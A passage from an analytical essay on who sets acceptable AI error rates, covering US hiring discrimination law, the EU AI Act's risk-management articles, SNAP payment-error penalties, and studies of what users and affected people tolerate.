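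If a provider can be liable as an agent, it has a reason to measure disparities across all its customers, which no single employer can do. The age claim also looks fairly safe from the federal retreat, because a separate statute covers age and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded that statute from its opinion.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, takes a different approach. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require ratios for age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley sued.

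In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many employers without a report were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

A duty to publish puts pressure on employers only if somebody checks that they publish, and New York City has done little checking. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the agency in charge, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

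Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have gone further. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the change as a move from risk management to transparency and consumer rights.

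Under the new law, people who are refused a job, a loan or a home with the help of an automated system must receive an explanation within 30 days. They can correct false personal data, but not a score or a prediction, and can ask for a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The law does not require companies to measure their error rates by group. Existing state law still governs liability for discrimination, but courts must divide the fault between developer and user, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

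Even this law faces opposition. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was on hold in October 2026 after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the earlier act in court. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. They generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, but exempt a tool used solely to assess whether applicants can do a job, if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to test for disparities.

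### Different thresholds for different groups

In US hiring, it is probably illegal to close a gap in error rates between groups by giving each group its own decision threshold. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts haven't settled whether every algorithmic score counts as such a test, but an employer would be taking a large risk by assuming that its own doesn't.

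The ban applies even if the adjustment would make the scores more accurate. Suppose women with a score of 60 do the job as well as men with a score of 70. A single cutoff of 65 then holds women to a higher standard, but the employer cannot add ten points to women's scores. It has to fix the test, for example by dropping questions that don't predict performance or by collecting better data on women.

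*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows the risk of intervening late. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had passed. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. The Supreme Court accepted that this was well below four-fifths, but held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates. The low ratio alone didn't give the city a strong basis for believing that it would lose a disparate-impact case, because the exam was job-related and nobody had shown an equally good alternative.

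The court also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of all races. Developers can reasonably take this to mean that they may compare models for disparities before release and then apply one model and one threshold to everybody. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This position is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, which the office keeps. Under that step, an employer that refuses an equally effective, less discriminatory model could lose to the applicants harmed by the refusal. But if it adopts the model because it is less discriminatory, other applicants might claim intentional discrimination.

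The EEOC's affirmative action guidelines described when an employer could voluntarily take race or sex into account to correct an adverse impact, and an employer could defend itself by showing that it had relied on them in good faith. The commission has now rescinded the guidelines, and employers can no longer use that defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

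Group thresholds are risky in Europe too. Treating somebody worse because of their race or sex is direct discrimination. British employers can justify indirect discrimination as proportionate, but they can't justify direct discrimination that way unless it is based on age. British law allows an employer to prefer a candidate from an under-represented group, but only as a tie-breaker between equally qualified people. Accurate statistics are no defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of sound actuarial data.

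### Whether the law should fix a number

A fixed number is useful to anyone building or buying a system because they can test for it before release, whereas a lawsuit settles the question years later, if at all. Mobley's case began in 2023, and in mid-2026 the court was still deciding which claims could proceed. A number is also harder to evade than a word such as "proportionate", especially for a company that would judge its own proportionality.

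Critics who find numerical tests too crude object that a ratio does not show why the groups differ or whether the tool works well. An employer could also satisfy the four-fifths rule by selecting a few more women at random, which would do nothing for the capable women the tool had misjudged. The federal government makes a similar objection to quotas, but people who want stronger protection for minorities can also make this argument.

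Others think the numerical limits are too lax. The four-fifths rule allows a group's selection rate to be up to 20% lower than the highest group's, and these shortfalls can multiply. If the ratio between the two rates is 0.85 at each of four hiring stages, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. Software shared across employers has a similar effect, because a person whom one popular tool misjudges may be turned down everywhere that uses it, even if each employer's ratio is acceptable.

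Both complaints are right about the four-fifths rule when it is treated as a verdict, but they are weaker when the number only triggers an investigation, which is roughly what the Guidelines intended. A fraud office could decide in advance that if the rates at which it flags honest claimants differ by more than one percentage point between any two groups, it will justify the gap or change the system before using it. That rule would catch the detector that flags 2% of one group and 8% of another. It would also need a minimum sample size, and someone would still have to defend the choice of one percentage point to the people who are flagged.

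## The view that the provider should set and justify its own limit

Product-safety regulators usually let the provider choose a figure such as that one percentage point, because no single number in law would suit all of AI's uses. The provider also knows the system's design and test results better than any official. On this view, the provider should set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, reduce the risks it finds, and document why it considers the risk that remains after all its safeguards, called the residual risk, acceptable.

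A number in a statute can also go out of date. If a law required 85% recall when that was hard to achieve, companies could keep selling systems with 85% recall long after better ones were available. They would find this harder if they had to keep justifying their own limits.

### Where the approach comes from

British safety law requires employers to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. An employer would probably have to install a £1.5 million safeguard that would prevent £1 million of harm, but could refuse if the safeguard cost £50 million. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI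 Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that some risk managers also require a greater disproportion when the risk is greater.

In guidance from 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death was 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk has to keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

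With a few assumptions, a provider could turn these bands into failure rates. Suppose each patient uses a symptom checker five times a year, and 1 in 100 missed emergencies is fatal. If the software misses an emergency in 1 of 1,000 uses, each patient's risk of dying from a miss is 5 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 20,000 a year. That falls in the middle band, so the provider must keep improving the software until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk becomes intolerable above 1 miss in 500 uses and broadly acceptable below 1 in 50,000. But the bands cover only deaths, and the regulator has no equivalent for a wrongful accusation of fraud.

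Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard that doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, adds safeguards and then judges the remaining risk against those criteria.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies a similar method to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then take measures so that the residual risk, from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who judges, but the provider runs the process and so makes the first judgement.

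Article 9 also comes close to requiring an acceptable failure rate. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting the threshold first matters because a company that measures a recall of 86% and then decides that 85% is enough has not really tested its system against a threshold. But the provider also picks the metric, and for a rare disease it could pick overall accuracy, on which software that finds no cases would still score highly.

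Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It sets no maximum difference in error rates between groups. A provider could collect representative data, document its checks carefully and still sell a system that is wrong twice as often about one group as about another, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

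Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This gives buyers a figure to hold the provider to. The provider must also report accuracy for particular groups in the technical documentation, which the authorities can request, but the instructions need to include it only "when appropriate". A hospital might therefore see only an average that hides differences in error rates between groups.

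### How much risk reduction is enough

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from medical device law, where it means as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the proposal left out that definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the requirement unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. Some safeguards also make a product useless. An electrosurgical tool, for example, is safer at low power but doesn't work if the power is too low.

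The history of medical devices supports their argument. In 2010 the Commission objected that the European version of ISO 14971 let manufacturers consider costs, and a later version ruled this out. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. At least one trade article advised companies to analyse the economic impact in a separate document. A few trade documents can't establish how common this practice was, but they suggest that a ban on considering costs may lead companies to hide the calculation.

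The European Parliament proposed softer wording in 2023, and the final Act adopted some of it:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
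| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |

The final Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, a limit the member states' governments had proposed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted "reasonableness" to govern the judgement of acceptability itself, with more involvement from regulators and affected groups. Article 9 includes only part of this, and lawyers still disagree about whether a provider may count a system's usefulness in its favour.

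Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the final text in the British way, as requiring providers to reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. Article 9 doesn't contain that rule, though it would be a sensible one. Teichmann also matches the Act's tiers to the British bands, with prohibited uses as intolerable, high-risk systems in the middle and minimal-risk systems as broadly acceptable. The match is loose because the bands are based on how dangerous an activity is, while the tiers are based mostly on what a system is for. Two hiring tools can be in the same tier even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other.

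For a classifier, "as far as technically feasible" can't apply to each type of error separately. A screening programme can eliminate missed cases by flagging everybody, or false alarms by flagging nobody, and both are technically feasible. The phrase makes sense for improvements that reduce one error without increasing the other, such as better training data. Once the provider has made those improvements, it still has to choose a decision threshold, guided only by the word "acceptable".

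### The postponement

The duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

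Companies can also keep selling an existing type of system without meeting the new duties if they lawfully put it on the market before the relevant date and don't significantly change its design. The exemption spares them from recertifying products that may work well, but it gives them a reason to avoid a redesign that would reduce an old system's errors.

The regulation makes bias easier to measure. A provider cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive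 data once they have corrected the bias. Anyone who wants to repeat the check after an update may therefore have to collect the data again. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

### The draft standard

A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft, which CEN-CENELEC released for comment in May 2026. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", wording almost identical to a sentence in ISO 14971.

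The draft starts with a management policy for setting the criteria. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and evaluates the risks against its criteria. It tests the system, adds controls and evaluates the remaining risks, first individually and then together. After release, it collects information from use and acts on it. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall risk, which matters because risks that are each tolerable can be too much together.

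Requiring an objective criterion does not prevent a provider from setting a terrible one, such as allowing up to 30% of honest claimants to be wrongly flagged. The draft expects providers to take account of the "state of the art", but defines this as what is generally accepted as good practice. If the whole industry tolerates a high error rate, a provider can meet that standard with a similar rate.

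An annex covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how a provider might set criteria for interfering with them. The annex is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but adds no requirements. The same committee has been drafting a separate standard on managing bias, prEN 18283.

### Whether companies should make this judgement

A company that sets its own limit pays for every improvement, while other people bear most of the harm from its errors. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that providers have a commercial interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. They acknowledge that Google may have been too cautious before, but a rival's product launch is not evidence that it was. They also quote the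 Commission's own view, from 2000, that deciding what risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

Standards bodies are not an obvious remedy. They consist mostly of people from industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part, or have little influence when they do.

Defenders can reply that a stricter-sounding law would still leave the judgement to companies. Under "as far as possible", someone has to decide when enough has been done, and industry custom would probably settle it. A written criterion can at least be inspected. If a company promised a false positive rate of no more than 1% and its system produces 3%, an authority can prove the failure without debating ethics. Writing the reasons down in advance also protects a careful provider from being judged only in hindsight after a rare accident.

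This reply works well against companies that break their own limits, but not against those that set bad ones. An authority that thinks 3% is too high has to argue about values with a company that has documented its reasons at length, and the Act sets no number that would settle the argument. People whom the system wrongly flags have no general right to see the file. A provider whose system has a use on the high-risk list can also avoid these duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, although it must document and register that conclusion.

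Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest that regulators should guide these judgements, that affected groups should contribute, and that providers should be cautious when they are uncertain. These measures would answer much of the objection, but the final Article 9 requires none of them. Whether they are adopted depends on what regulators and standards bodies do before December 2027.

### Whether rights fit a scale of probability and severity

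The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. This works reasonably well for injuries, but some scholars think that measuring a fundamental right this way is a contradiction. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall think that rights and measurement are compatible, but show how much depends on definitions that the Act leaves open (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

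Even the probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. A 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm per use sounds negligible, but over a million uses, at least one serious harm is almost certain. A provider might also treat harms it has never observed as having zero probability, which would reward it for collecting little data. If it tests 100 cases and sees no harm, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, by the rule of three. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing whichever interpretation suits the provider "risk hacking", and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

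Severity is harder to measure, because a lost chance of a fair hearing has no natural unit. Courts sometimes award money for a violation, as when one EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data. But such an award compensates for a past violation and does not make it acceptable to commit another for the same amount.

Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank harms by severity without pricing them. Rankings avoid the need for a common unit, but multiplying them by probabilities can give arbitrary results. Suppose a provider scores both severity and probability from 1 to 3. A rare wrongful arrest scores 3 × 1 and a common minor delay scores 1 × 3, so they tie. If the provider instead labels the same severity levels 1, 10 and 100, the arrest scores 100 and the delay still scores 3.

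Their solution is to consider severity first. A regulator or provider would identify the gravest harms and only then estimate how likely they are, so that a terrible outcome would not be overlooked because it was improbable. They argue that the Act already does this, because its high-risk list consists of uses where the harm could be severe. This is a good way to decide which risks to examine, but it works less well when small harms accumulate, as with social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. It also doesn't produce a failure rate. A team may agree that wrongful arrest is worse than delay and still not know how many wrongful arrests per 100,000 searches would be acceptable.

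### A law that puts a price on errors

In US food aid, legislators have chosen the number themselves. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food. States decide who qualifies, and the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Under a law of 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must start paying part of that cost in October 2027. Their share starts at 5% of benefits and rises with the error rate. (By October 2026, a Senate committee had approved a farm bill that would delay the charges.)

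The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Auditors estimate it from a random sample of cases, ignoring small errors (up to $56 in 2024). The limit applies to the whole process, whether a caseworker or a computer made the mistake, so a state that uses AI doesn't need a separate limit for the software.

The price is clear but crude. A state that issues $4 billion in benefits would owe $200 million at an error rate of 6% and nothing at 5.99%, a difference of only $400,000 in wrong payments. Because the rate is estimated from a sample, a state whose true rate is exactly 6% has roughly an even chance of being charged.

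A penalty this large gives states a strong reason to look for better methods. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated having experienced staff check selected cases before states paid out. In one version, a statistical model picked the cases most likely to contain errors. In another, a language model flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. A third combined the two.

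Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, compared with 25 for the statistical model alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where the combined method and the statistical model alone both worked, the model alone typically cost about seven times as much. The AI couldn't find income that an applicant had never disclosed, so some states also needed ordinary checks.

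Much of this advantage comes from the study's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed, without running a language model on any case files, that it would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right. Staff would take five minutes to check each flag and would correct 80% of the real errors, or about eight minutes per correction. An ordinary check would take ten minutes and find an existing error half the time. If only one check in five covered a part of the case with an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below a 6% error rate ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect. The public data also leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states started the analysis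 with a lower error rate than their official one.

The study supports a pilot, and it suggests that a price on errors can make careful checking worthwhile. But a state can also reduce its error rate by asking applicants for more documents, which may drive eligible families away. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. The auditors sample only households that receive benefits, so the payment error rate doesn't count families the state wrongly turns away.

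## The view that users and affected people should decide what is tolerable

On this view, the people who bear a system's failures should decide how many are tolerable. When a state wrongly refuses a family food aid, the family has to live with the mistake, not the legislators who set the 6% limit. The people affected know best how a failure harms them, including harms that officials never record, such as having to borrow from relatives for a month. They also have the strongest claim to decide, because accepting a risk for yourself is different from having a company impose it on you. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows the odds better.

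A practical argument also supports this view. People abandon tools whose mistakes they find intolerable, so a provider that misjudges their limit may build a system that passes all its tests but goes unused.

### Users and affected people

A user operates a system or acts on its output, while an affected person is someone the system makes a prediction about. A radiologist who is tired of false alarms can ignore the software or ask the hospital to switch it off. But a patient may never learn that software analyzed the scan, and someone whose old custody photograph turns up in a police search may not know about the search.

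Users' complaints also reach the provider more easily than those of affected people. False alarms annoy a radiologist every day, but a missed tumour may not come to light for a year, and the patient suffers for it. A company that relies on user feedback will tend to fix the false alarms first.

Researchers can also overlook the people a system affects. Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Interface*, drew 269 observations from interviews and focus groups about software that looks for unusual behaviour in security video. The participants, who were security staff, local business owners and police, worried more about false alarms as the stakes rose. The study lacks the views of the people on camera. In a test with 40 real events, the software raised 41 alerts, of which 11 were false. A false alert mostly gives security staff another clip to review, but a shopper whom a guard stops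 at the door would consider it much more serious.

### Ways of asking

Interviews and workshops are a good way to learn which failures people care about and why. They give an engineer a list of failure types for a hazard analysis and some idea of the harm each one does. In a British focus group of people with criminal records, one participant doubted that an officer would overrule a face match, and expected an arrest "to be sure", with an innocent person losing eight hours. But an engineer can't tell from a handful of interviews how common a view is or what limit to set.

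Choice experiments produce numbers by making people give something up. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, recruited 181 people through the newsletter of a British sight-loss charity. Participants ranked 13 ways of reading eye scans, which differed in error rate, waiting time, who read the scan first and who checked it. The researchers used the rankings to calculate how desirable each feature was:

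| Feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Error rate of 5% / 10% / 20% | 0.86 / 0.07 / −0.93 |
| Checked by a human / by AI / by nobody | 0.90 / 0.74 / −1.65 |
| Result in one / two / four days | 0.20 / 0.10 / −0.30 |
| First read by a human / by AI | 0.01 / −0.01 |

The scores can be added and compared. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% is worth 0.79, and getting the result in one day instead of four is worth about 0.49. The average participant would therefore wait three more days to halve the errors, which can help a team choose between a fast process and a careful one.

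The team should also be cautious about how patients understood the error rates. A 20% error rate with a human check scores higher (−0.03) than a 5% error rate with no check (−0.79), probably because patients assumed that the checker would catch most of the errors. Surveys and specifications both need to state whether an error rate applies before or after the check. The researchers also chose the three error rates, so nobody could ask for 1%, and more than half of the 374 people who started the survey didn't finish it.

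Pairwise comparisons can directly determine a decision threshold. In the screening example, an interviewer could offer the lower threshold, which causes about 400 more false alarms for each extra case it finds. A participant who refuses judges a missed case to be less than about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. If they then accept a version with only 20 more false alarms for each extra case, they judge a missed case to be more than 20 times as bad. The next question tests a ratio of about 90, midway between 20 and 400 on a multiplicative scale, and three such questions narrow the range to within a factor of 1.5. The cost formula then converts the ratio into a threshold. Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues developed a method of this kind for classifiers in 2019. One careless answer can send the search in the wrong direction, so the interviewer needs to repeat some questions.

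Citizen deliberation is a slower method in which a group of ordinary people hears from experts, discusses the evidence over several sessions and makes recommendations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together about 50 people for its Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020. The members called for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for biometric technology. Such recommendations give engineers conditions to meet but seldom an error rate. Deliberation is most useful when people want to challenge the terms of the choice, which a choice experiment doesn't let them do.

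### Whether people demand more of machines

At a Copenhagen hospital, new software for diagnosing knee arthritis misdiagnosed its first patient. The team was surprised by its own scepticism and asked colleagues how many mistakes were acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 44 staff, from radiologists to secretaries. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI.

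In an earlier test, the same software had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had rates of 10–14%. A limit of 6.8% would have ruled out the software, and the radiologists too if the hospital had applied it to them.

The evidence for a difference between the two limits is weaker than it appears. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have allowed 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the original result. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

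Some specialists set an even higher standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist.

The best-known numbers are for self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated how acceptable risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people would be with human drivers, and another group rated the same risks with self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, which means 75–80% fewer deaths.

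*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, added 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio there was 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. The 81% reduction in injury crashes that insurance researchers found for Waymo would meet the average injury ratio in both countries. Participants did not name a ratio themselves, which is a strength of the method because asking people outright how much safer a machine should be invites them to demand more of it.

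The absolute limits are much harder to use. Half of the Koreans would accept human driving only if it killed no more than 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the real figure was 8.5. In China the real risk was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. A regulator who applied these limits would have to ban both human-driven and self-driving cars. The ratio may still be informative if people understate their tolerance by about the same factor for both kinds of car, but nobody has shown that they do.

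On average, the macular patients hardly cared whether a human or an AI read their scans, possibly because every scenario gave an error rate and they didn't have to guess how good the AI was. But that can't be the whole explanation. In another study by the Korean survey's team, 292 Chinese students trusted a self-driving car less than a taxi driver, even though both were described as being as safe as the average driver. They were also less willing to accept the car's risks, and lower trust explained this more than fear did.

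### What happens after people see mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered participants money for accurate forecasts and let them rely on either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the person. This pattern could undermine any limit based on users' reactions, because users who can switch off a system may replace it with something worse.

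Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since people may start out trusting a machine and lose that trust when it fails. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This helps designers get a system accepted, but it complicates setting a limit on failures, because feeling in control can make people more tolerant without making the system any better.

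Doctors who use language models to write up their consultations seem fairly tolerant of errors. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, included 141 who used such tools. Of these, 44% found errors in 10–30% of the notes, but 52% called the errors insignificant or minor. They can correct a note before it does any harm, and 41% corrected nearly all of them. Doctors who found the errors intolerable had presumably stopped using the tools, so these figures would not include them.

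Users may also tolerate errors because they haven't noticed them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, about 200 people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Among those warned that the AI could be wrong, 93% reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest. Participants who followed the biased advice more often also found the AI more helpful. A high satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that a system's failure rate is acceptable.

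### False alarms or misses

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested whether users dislike false alarms most, as designers often assume. They used an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. Two versions were each right half the time, but one was set to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. People rated the version that avoided misses as more accurate and were more willing to accept it. A plausible explanation is that ignoring a wrong suggestion takes a second, while finding a missed request means reading the whole email. The preference may therefore depend more on the effort of fixing each error in that program than on a general dislike of misses.

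Experience with a system can change what staff consider tolerable, as a hospital study in Glasgow found. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of a program that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. They interviewed 16 staff beforehand and 14 of them again at least five months after it arrived. At first, radiologists and radiographers expected a lot of false alarms and said they preferred those to missed cancers. They did get a lot, and few of them found the number acceptable. One radiologist had sought second opinions on young patients whose X-rays they would otherwise have called normal.

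The eight patients in the study disagreed, preferring a few anxious days and a prompt scan to weeks of uncertainty. Eight people can't settle the matter, and only two had cancer, but the disagreement makes sense because each false alarm takes up a radiologist's time, whereas patients gain from the speed. If the hospital had set its threshold from the first staff interviews, it would have had more false alarms than staff turned out to accept. A threshold based on the second interviews might be too strict for patients.

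### Different limits within one profession

Lawyers need different limits for different tasks. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that the acceptable rate of invented citations is different for an exploratory research memo than for a brief filed with a court. An invented citation in a memo wastes the time of whoever looks it up, while one in a court filing can damage the client's case and lead to sanctions. One database lists more than 2,200 incidents of lawyers and others citing material that AI made up.

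Suppose software invents 1% of the citations it writes, and a document has 30 citations. The chance that at least one is false is 26%, which may be tolerable in a memo. Getting that chance below 1% in a court filing would require a rate of about 0.03% per citation, or a lawyer who catches nearly all the false ones.

The limit also depends on how easy an error is to catch. A lawyer can look up every citation, but nothing in a draft reveals a relevant case that the software left out. The lawyer could reasonably tolerate more invented citations than omissions, even if both would do equal harm once they reached the judge.

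Public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, draw similar distinctions. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 current or former defenders and an investigator. Almost all wanted AI to help them review evidence such as body-camera footage, where they could use it for a first pass and check the original recording. One said a courtroom tool would have to be nearly perfect, because a lawyer can't stop mid-argument to check it.

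Checking isn't always realistic, though. Cheong and colleagues note that a lawyer might check the citations in a motion in two hours, but could not check 200 hours of video. If the software misses the one clip that would clear the defendant, perhaps nobody will find it. The lawyers who were willing to use AI for a first pass are users, but the people who would go to prison are their clients, and the study did not interview any of them.

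Williams raises the more basic problem that lawyers can't choose a sensible limit without knowing how often their tools fail. Earlier studies found that general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions wrongly and that commercial research tools failed on 17–33%. But each study tested particular tools at one moment, and the models have changed since. Courts and bar associations nevertheless tell lawyers to understand the limits of their tools, and advise legal aid offices to measure their own error rates, so users who have to decide without the evidence mostly take on the blame for errors.

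### What the British public accepts from the police

Two large surveys in early 2025 measured public opinion of police face recognition. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 64% of 3,920 people in England and Wales supported it and 11% opposed it. In a survey of 3,216 people across the UK for the ICO, the data protection regulator, 63% were comfortable with it and 18% were uncomfortable.

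In the Home Office survey, 49% were concerned about false identification, though only 20% chose bias as a concern. When the ICO asked people for the three most important things for regulation to ensure, 53% included accuracy and 33% included a lack of bias. Neither survey's headline results show how many false matches people would accept in return for a given number of correct ones, which an engineer would need to know.

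Groups that face higher error rates seem to answer differently. Black respondents to the Home Office survey were more likely than others to oppose the technology. In the ICO survey, 40% of Black women were comfortable with police use, compared with 64% of white women and 70% of Black men. The difference between Black women and Black men is consistent with the National Physical Laboratory's test of the custody search, which found a far higher false positive rate for Black women.

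This striking match does not prove that the errors explain the attitudes. The survey included at most about 43 Black women, so the true figure could easily be anywhere between 25% and 55%. The laboratory's results also came out after both surveys, so respondents could not have known them. The same timing weakens the general finding of public support, because respondents could not take into account a bias that ministers already knew about.

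### How much the answers depend on the question

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. About 8% of people in the Home Office survey said that the police should never use live cameras to find suspects. When those people were shown a list of crimes, 54% of them accepted it for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every crime. Their first answer may have been careless, or the word "murder" may have made them forget that the cameras scan everybody who walks past. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

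The ICO survey found a similar reversal. Most respondents (70%) agreed that police should tell people when and where they use live cameras. But after reading that people might then cover their faces or avoid the area, 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency.

Answers can also reflect opinions about something other than the technology. Support for police face recognition was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. A scandal about police conduct could therefore change the error rate people consider acceptable, even if the software stayed the same.

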